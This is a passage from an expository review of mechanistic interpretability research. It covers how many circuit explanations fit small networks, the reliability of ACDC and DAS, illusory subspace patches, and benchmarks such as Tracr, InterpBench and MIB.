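One cluster of networks classified almost all the test strings as false, as the nesting rule requires, and another classified almost all of them as true, as the counting rule requires. A third, smaller cluster classified them by their first bracket. That rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these networks can't have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) ended up in this cluster. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones learned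 either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on their settings and random seed.

The training data can also affect which solution a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how each training string affects the two solutions' local learning coefficients, which measure how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. In theory, if two solutions fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. Strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets had the largest effect, and reweighting them in training changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule. This supports the theory, although ordinary training does not necessarily follow Bayesian learning.

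Tests on unfamiliar strings showed which rule a network follows, but not how it implements that rule. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention distinguishes positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. A nested string has no such positions. Some of these heads always attended to such positions. Others attended to them only if the string also ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Networks with heads of either kind usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, so attention patterns on familiar data helped predict behaviour on new data.

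Yet when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types work against the nesting rule. They argue that the patterns can be useful symptoms even when they are not causes, much as red hair can help predict how someone responds to painkillers. This answers one side of the debate over attention by treating explanation as a way to predict behavior, but a researcher who wants to locate a gate still needs the cause. Ablation on familiar data may not be enough to find it, because a head's effect on that data was only weakly correlated with its effect on the unfamiliar strings that distinguish the rules.

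## Counting the explanations that fit one network

Different networks trained on bracket matching or modular addition can reach the same accuracy with different algorithms. Several explanations of a single network may also pass the same tests, even when a researcher has all its weights and can change any activation. Méloux and colleagues counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

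### Two ways to search a small network

Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation has to name the logic gates that the network uses and the neurons that compute them. (Logic gates are functions of bits, such as AND and OR, and have nothing to do with gates on a route.)

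The first strategy is to locate a circuit in the network before identifying the algorithm it computes. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible subnetwork, ran each one on its own and kept the circuits that got all the answers right. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

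The second strategy begins with an algorithm, such as

p = A OR B

q = A AND B

output = p AND NOT q

The researcher picks neurons that might stand for p and q, and tests the choice by activation patching. With inputs 1 and 1, both p and q are 1 and the output is 0. If q is given the value it has for inputs 0 and 0, the algorithm's output becomes 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. Copying the activations of the neurons chosen for q from the network's run on 0 and 0 into its run on 1 and 1 should also change the network's output to 1. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found mappings with perfect IIA for both, 159 in total, not counting redundant ones.

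### What the counts consist of

The 45,500 explanations are less of a problem than they seem, because the first strategy involves no interventions on the neurons' values. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations. The first two agree on every neuron except the output neuron, which reads two earlier neurons, a and b:

| Inputs | a | b | Output as NOT a | Output as b AND NOT a |
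|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ only in the last row, which no input produces. Patching can produce it by combining a from the second row with b from the third, so a single swap should rule out one interpretation.

Half of the 24 interpretations also treat one first-layer neuron as NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and its neighbour as NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), while the other half do the reverse. As the thresholds in the list show, both neurons have a high activation when neither input is 1, a middle one when one input is 1, and a low one when both are. A researcher who has to label each level 0 or 1 can give the middle level either label. This ambiguity comes from describing the neurons in bits, and it would disappear if the description allowed a neuron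 to represent how many of its inputs are 1.

The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed the intervention test. In the network with the 24 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues used interventions to test all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and found valid mappings for four of them.

### Network size and number of tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first strategy's counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

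Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a drop because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so these trends do not predict how many explanations a language model would have.

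Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this is limited evidence about larger networks. None of the networks in the study had attention layers.

The result also depends on the criteria. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers on its own, so adding a harmless connection to one perfect circuit could produce another. Researchers could also require that the parts left out make no difference in the intact network, or that an explanation pass both kinds of test. The experiments show that common criteria, applied separately, do not pick out one explanation. Stricter criteria might, although Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit was not enough.

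### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated ACDC, the automated search that deletes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target.

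The task was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each model and condition gave 75 circuits. Overlap in the table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on others |
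|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Two searches on the same band gave circuits almost as different as two searches on different bands, yet the circuits worked nearly as well on words from other bands. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 71 percent in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. Larger models probably have more interchangeable connections, and each search keeps a different subset of them.

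Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation. The circuits would still be incompatible explanations by the standard of Méloux and colleagues, because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Two of the supporting tests are weaker than they look. In one, the researchers added each band's "specific" edges to the strict core and found that this helped other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as the band itself. But in all five models, the band's own gain was as large as the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and the researchers also report that edges unique to one band close almost none of that gap. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the strict core, including edges shared by several bands, which would naturally help all of them.

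In the other test, they swapped the residual vector at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94 percent of the time. But this figure is for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer, the vector largely determines the answer, so the swap would work whatever mechanism had produced the vector.

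The transfer of whole circuits is better evidence, though in Pythia-1.4B it was uneven in a way the averages don't show. Circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1 percent on more common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation, because its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

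### Scoring components or connections

As with the name-choice circuit in GPT-2 small, the scores depend on whether connections outside the circuit stay switched on. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

The strict core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level scoring and from 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level scoring. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so a very incomplete circuit could look almost complete. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level scores, which can support claims that certain components matter but not claims about the route between them.

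Even their edge-level scores don't distinguish a gate from a carrier. Pythia-70M has six layers, each with eight heads and an MLP, and its graph has 1,324 edges. We get that number by counting each connection into a head once, instead of separately for queries, keys and values. An edge could therefore control a head's attention in one condition and supply the content that head copies in another, and the two circuits would still look the same.

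### A task with two known routes

The result for copying would mean little if these methods always found a single mechanism, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small Transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and output the last token's partner from a table memorised in training.

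Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not memory, while removing the MLPs in those layers damaged memory but not copying. In a circuit search on these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect two mechanisms that are clearly separate, but mechanisms in a pretrained model may be harder to tell apart.

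The cue acts on a learned gate, since it determines which of two routes produces the answer. But the search probably could not have found the part that reads the cue. For each rule, the corrupted prompts had different content but the same cue, so a connection that carried only the cue would have the same value in both runs, and ACDC would delete it. To find the gate, the search would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue.

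### When one task has several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, warn of the opposite mistake, in which a single circuit hides several mechanisms. They first mixed equal parts of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, where a score of 1 matches the full model.

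| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15 percent were otherwise found only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28 percent in both. High faithfulness on both tasks, as in the last row, therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

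Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They varied the wording, the number of names or the position of the answer, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
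| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on retrieving the eighth item. Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs in the last column the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one circuit in a pair works on the other's task, its mechanism may include the other's or just overlap with it.

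To find such differences without knowing the variants in advance, the researchers estimated how much each edge contributed to each answer, grouped prompts with similar estimates, and searched for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them for four of these pairs, while random grouping did this for two. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It can therefore suggest where to look, but it cannot establish how many mechanisms there are.

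The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The circuits of Rai and colleagues transferred in all nine cases when the task was continuing a repeated sequence, which is close to the copying task in the Pythia models. Changing how common the words are leaves the structure of a prompt intact, whereas adding a third name might require the model to perform further steps.

A failed transfer still has two possible explanations. The variants may use different mechanisms, or each search may have found a different incomplete part of the same one. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but apparently not for variation between searches. Repeating each search on new prompts of the same variant would help. In the Pythia study, circuits from repeated searches worked on each other's prompts even when they shared few edges. If that were also true here, a failure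 between variants would be stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ. If the failure disappeared when both circuits were allowed more edges, incomplete circuits would be the more likely explanation.

The most direct evidence would come from the full model, as it did in the cue task. If removing one set of components damages only the first variant and removing another damages only the second, the variants depend on different parts. Not finding this pattern would be less informative, because backup components could hide it.

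### Swaps that use a dormant path

Algorithms can also fit a network too easily if researchers are free to choose where to look. Many mapping methods draw on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if their states can be matched so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Since a variable in the algorithm may be spread over many neurons, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction or subspace to swap between two runs. Training adjusts it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

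Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a swap can work through a path the network does not normally use. Their example has three hidden units. With weights that fit their description, the network is

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through h₃, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 by replacing the part of its state along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the same part from a run with x = 5. The two states differ by (2, 2, 0) along that direction, so the patched state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The patch works only because it gives h₂ a value that it never has in normal use, so it wrongly suggests that h₁ and h₂ carry x to the output.

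Makelov and colleagues propose repeating the patch after removing the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. Here only h₂ remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the repeated patch has no effect, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. They also recommend comparing how much the activations vary along the two parts.

Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of the Wu group's arguments was that an explanation found with DAS still lets researchers predict and control the network, whatever path the intervention takes.

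Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine a related puzzle, which is that swapping a learned part of a state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. For small changes, the effect of swapping along a direction d of length 1 is approximately

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each unit. The effects along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap. In the network above, w is (0, 2, 1), Δ is (4, 0, 4), and the formula is exact:

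| Part swapped | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| Whole state | 4 |

A part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. The direction with the largest effect in this network would change the output by 8.3, about twice as much as the whole state. The effect of the illusory direction in the first row is no larger than that of the whole state, so this comparison would not expose it. The check by Makelov and colleagues is still necessary.

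Tanyel and Ayvaz found large excesses in real models. On a movie-review task, they trained DAS on the last state before the output with its usual objective, which rewards ever larger effects. Swapping a single learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B then changed the answer three times as much as swapping the whole state, and across six small models the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to match the effect of swapping the whole state, which is strong evidence that the excess comes mainly from the training objective.

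Excesses appeared inside the network even at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Most of them worked through attention. A learned direction could draw attention to a token that swapping the whole state left unchanged, so the direction could seem to reveal a gate that the network does not control from that position.

### Mappings that fit any network

DAS normally uses linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

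Two of these assumptions roughly explain why. If different inputs always produce different activations, a complex enough mapping can recover the input from the activation and use it to compute any variable in the algorithm. If every possible output also has some activation that leads the later layers to produce it, the mapping can translate each intervention into an activation that gives the required output. The match then comes from the mapping's computation rather than the network's.

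Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random, untrained weights. Their mappings reached an IIA of 100 percent on a task of choosing between two names, even though the models could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler mappings achieved a perfect score. The complexity of the mapping required may therefore be evidence about the network, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. As a minimum control, researchers can fit the same type of mapping to an untrained copy of the network, much as they test probes on shuffled labels.

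This proof does not cover linear mappings, but using only linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. Simple mappings do not guarantee a unique explanation either, since the 159 mappings in the XOR network were simple ones that only assigned values to groups of neurons.

### Explanations that only need to work

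One reply to these results is that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict a network's behaviour, control it or make decisions. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different basic quantities but predict the same results.

This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to steer a model. If changing a direction reliably changes the answer, it may not matter whether the network normally uses that direction. The comparison with mechanics is less apt for gates, because rival explanations of a gate that seem equivalent usually predict different results if someone cuts a particular connection.

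A drawback of the pragmatic view is that success with one set of interventions may not carry over to others. In the three-unit network, the direction (1, 1, 0) predicts the output on every input and controls it when swapped. But an engineer who relied on this direction and removed the first two units to block the signal would see no change in the output, because x would still reach it through h₃. If further training changed the weight on h₃, the output would change while the activation along the direction stayed the same.

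## Transformers whose mechanism is known in advance

Several explanations of one network can pass the same tests, so passing them does not show that a method found the correct explanation. If researchers know the mechanism beforehand, they can check the method's explanation against it directly. To set this up, they can write the mechanism into the weights or train a network to use it.

### A program compiled into weights

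*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles short programs into Transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a Transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP. A "select" instruction, which determines which positions to attend to, becomes a QK matrix, and an "aggregate" instruction, which averages a value over those positions, becomes an OV matrix.

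This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first MLP writes is_x into a separate dimension. A head in the next attention layer carries out the other two lines. Its QK matrix compares positions and gives a high score to every position up to the current one. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100, so the softmax divides the attention almost equally among the selected positions and leaves almost none for the rest. The OV matrix moves is_x to the output dimension. At position 3, the head averages the values 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3.

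The gate in this head depends only on position, but a second program, which sorts numbers, has a gate that depends on content. Its first attention layer and MLP compute each number's place in the sorted order. A head in the next attention layer uses that place as the key and each token's position as the query, so the first position attends to the smallest number, the second to the next smallest, and so on. (The heads here can attend to later positions, unlike those in a language model.) This is key composition, and a correct method must report it as such.

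But compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Each variable has its own dimensions throughout the network, and most weights are zero. If one head writes a variable that another does not use, their composition score should be exactly 0, whereas even unrelated heads in GPT-2 small overlap slightly.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream with a learned projection. They trained the projection to preserve every layer's output and kept all other weights fixed. The fraction program still worked when they reduced its stream from 14 dimensions to 6. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each number's place as a single quantity, while the compiled network used a separate dimension for each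 place. The mechanism had therefore changed slightly, even though the projection was trained to preserve the original layer outputs, and the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead used gradient descent to train 86 small Transformers that each contain a chosen circuit. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a RASP program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the name-choice circuit in GPT-2 small. (In the cue-controlled task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the researchers had to establish the two routes by ablation after training.)

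The method assigns each part of the program to a head or MLP. During training, it replaces one variable in the program with its value on another input, does the same with the assigned component, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. This leaves a loophole. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and only the component a is assigned:

a = 3x + 2, h₁ = x, h₂ = −x

output = a + h₁ + h₂

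The output is always right, and swapping a has the right effect because h₁ and h₂ cancel. But swapping h₁ alone changes the output, so someone using an ordinary patching test would include h₁ in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping an unassigned component. For the 69 networks they trained later, they swapped about half of the unassigned components at once, to discourage components from learning to act as backups.

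The weights look much more like those of a normally trained network than compiled weights do. For one MLP matrix, the KL divergence from the normally trained network's weight distribution was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version.

In the 16 program-based networks of the main evaluation, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of the outputs, and usually none. But the circuits account for the outputs less well under other interventions. In the network containing the fraction program described above, Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. Almost no outputs then stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and about 84 percent stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The mechanism is therefore known mainly for the kind of swap used in training.

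InterpBench's answer key also doesn't record whether a head does its job through its QK matrix, its OV matrix or both, which is the detail that matters most for gates. This is because training assigns jobs only to whole heads. InterpBench can therefore show whether a method finds the right heads and connections, but not whether it can distinguish a gate from a carrier. The compiled networks can be used to test that distinction.

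### How the discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, with four other methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components as possible while preserving the output, and an edge version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch without running it:

estimated effect = (patched value − original value) × slope of the output

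For vectors, this is an inner product. A variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two values.

Each method ranked the possible connections, and the researchers used AUC to score the ranking against the planted circuit. The middle column below gives the probability that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network exceeds the other method's score on another randomly chosen network, with ties counting as half.

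| Compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC was clearly better than the first two methods and had a small lead over the other two. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. Finding no significant difference in a test on 16 networks cannot establish this, although the 56 percent suggests that any gap is modest.

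Plain EAP's poor result may be due more to the networks than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the slopes in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right output. If the output is flat around the original value, EAP estimates almost no effect, even when the full patch would change the answer.

### MIB: one known circuit among many unknown ones

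*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding the variables that a model computes. The tasks are choosing between names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and one small network trained with the InterpBench method. Only the small network has a known circuit, and only for choosing between names. For every other combination of model and task, the circuit track measures faithfulness.

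Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness f as the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, counting from a model with everything ablated. They compute it for circuits with 0.1 percent to 100 percent of the model's edges, then combine the results into a distance:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where k is the proportion of edges kept. A perfect score is 0. If a random ranking recovers nothing until it has more than half the edges, the range up to 0.5 contributes 0.5, and the straight line from there to the full model contributes 0.25. The total is 0.75, close to what random circuits actually scored. Since circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges occupy only 1 percent of the range, a good CMD says little about whether a method finds very small circuits.

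The next table shows results for choosing between names. The first column of numbers is the AUC on the known circuit (higher is better), and the other two are CMD (lower is better). "Other prompt" and "average" refer to the replacement values used in the search.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
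| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, other prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The two kinds of score can disagree sharply. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it tests each edge separately and, being slow, was run on fewer examples. Changing the replacement values made little difference to EAP on the known circuit but changed its CMD on GPT-2 small about tenfold. The evaluation uses values from another prompt, so a method can get a better CMD partly because its search resembles the evaluation. One small network is not enough to rank the methods, but it does show that high faithfulness does not guarantee recovery of the true circuit.

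Plain EAP also did fairly well on several ordinary models, which makes it more likely that its failure on InterpBench came from the unusual slopes.

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for features that behave like one of its variables. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. While the model adds 17 and 25, researchers can give the features the values they have for 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the features represent the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. With DAS, the best method on average in Llama, the output matched the prediction in 54 percent of cases across layers and 65 percent in the best layer. In Gemma, the figures were 31 and 35 percent.

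These algorithms are only hypotheses about how the models work, so a low score could mean that DAS missed the carried 1 or that the model adds in some other way. Comparisons between methods are safer. DAS averaged 74 percent in Llama for the position of the right answer in the easier science questions, compared with 69 percent for a learned selection of ordinary activation dimensions and 55 percent for a selection of SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than ordinary dimensions for this purpose.

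A shared task later in 2025 invited other groups to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples. Discarding those edges lowered the CMD on GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02, but gave a CMD of 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs. In the variable track, modified versions of DAS raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 percent, though one of them scored 53 percent on the carried 1, no better than before.

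None of the circuit submissions has a score on the network with the known circuit, so they demonstrate gains in faithfulness but not recovery of a true mechanism. Arad and colleagues also warn that non-linear mappings may find variables that the model does not contain, a problem that Sutter and colleagues established with a general proof.

### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can also make a network easier to read without choosing its mechanism. One way is weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on Python code while keeping all but the largest weights at zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Unlike parameter decomposition, which takes apart a finished network, this method limits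 the connections from the start of training.

For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average value. One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. The first is active for both single and double marks, and the second is positive for one type and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys and the second's in its values, so the first signal opens the gate at the quotation mark and the head carries the second to the end of the string. This is an unusually clear example of a gate and a carrier in a network that learned both by predicting text.

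The researchers found that such a circuit could do its task when they ablated the rest of the network, and that the network failed at the task when they ablated the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with a similar loss. A small circuit is easier to check completely, but these tests do not prove that it is the only one that would pass.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. Larger networks had a better trade-off, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

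To connect the results to ordinary models, they trained mappings between the activations of a sparse network and those of an existing dense one. Changing an interpretable feature in the sparse network could then produce a related change in the dense one. They call these results preliminary. The dense network might still do the task differently from the sparse one, since just changing how freely attention could vary was enough to switch networks between two methods of modular addition.

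### Proving a bound from an account of the weights

Researchers can also test an account of a mechanism by what they can prove with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used accounts of small Transformers to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy at outputting the largest of a few numbers.

With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A shorter proof might use the account that one head attends most to the largest number and copies it. In an invented network of this kind, suppose the largest number's attention score exceeds each of the others by at least Δ. Its attention weight is then at least

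1/(1 + 3e^(−Δ))

which is 0.87 for Δ = 3. Suppose also that full attention to the largest number puts its logit at least 2 ahead of every rival, and full attention to another number puts it at most 6 behind. The right answer then leads by at least

0.87 × 2 − 0.13 × 6 = 0.96

so the network must be correct on all such inputs. If attention scores depend only on the number attended to, checking Δ takes 2,016 comparisons between pairs of numbers instead of 16.8 million runs. If two numbers have scores only 0.5 apart, however, the guaranteed lead becomes −3.2. The network may still answer correctly, but the proof has to count the input as a possible error.

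Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and checked them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. A bound that is both tight and short to prove is therefore good evidence that the account captures what makes the network accurate. The proof must be short as well, because running the network on every input gives the tightest bound of all. The method does not show that the account is unique, since another might support an equally good proof.

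A loose bound is harder to interpret, because the account may be wrong, or it may be right but leave small irregularities in the weights unexplained. If three unexplained terms can each lower the lead by 0.5, the proof must allow for a loss of 1.5, even if the terms nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a main obstacle, and it is likely to get worse in networks with more layers.

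### From planted circuits to ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods that cannot find a planted circuit will not give faithful results on large models. Plain EAP is a reason for caution about this claim, since it failed on networks with unusual slopes but did fairly well on ordinary ones. Success on the benchmark is also hard to generalise, because each network has a single task and its training discourages the redundancy that complicated the analysis of GPT-2 small.

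Gupta and colleagues found that in the network with the planted name-choice circuit, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99 percent of the time, while swapping one outside it almost never did. In GPT-2 small, they measured an average effect of 0.028 for components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described and 0.009 for those outside it, excluding the first MLP. Recovering the planted circuit shows that a method can find a sharply bounded mechanism when there is one, but GPT-2 small may not have one.
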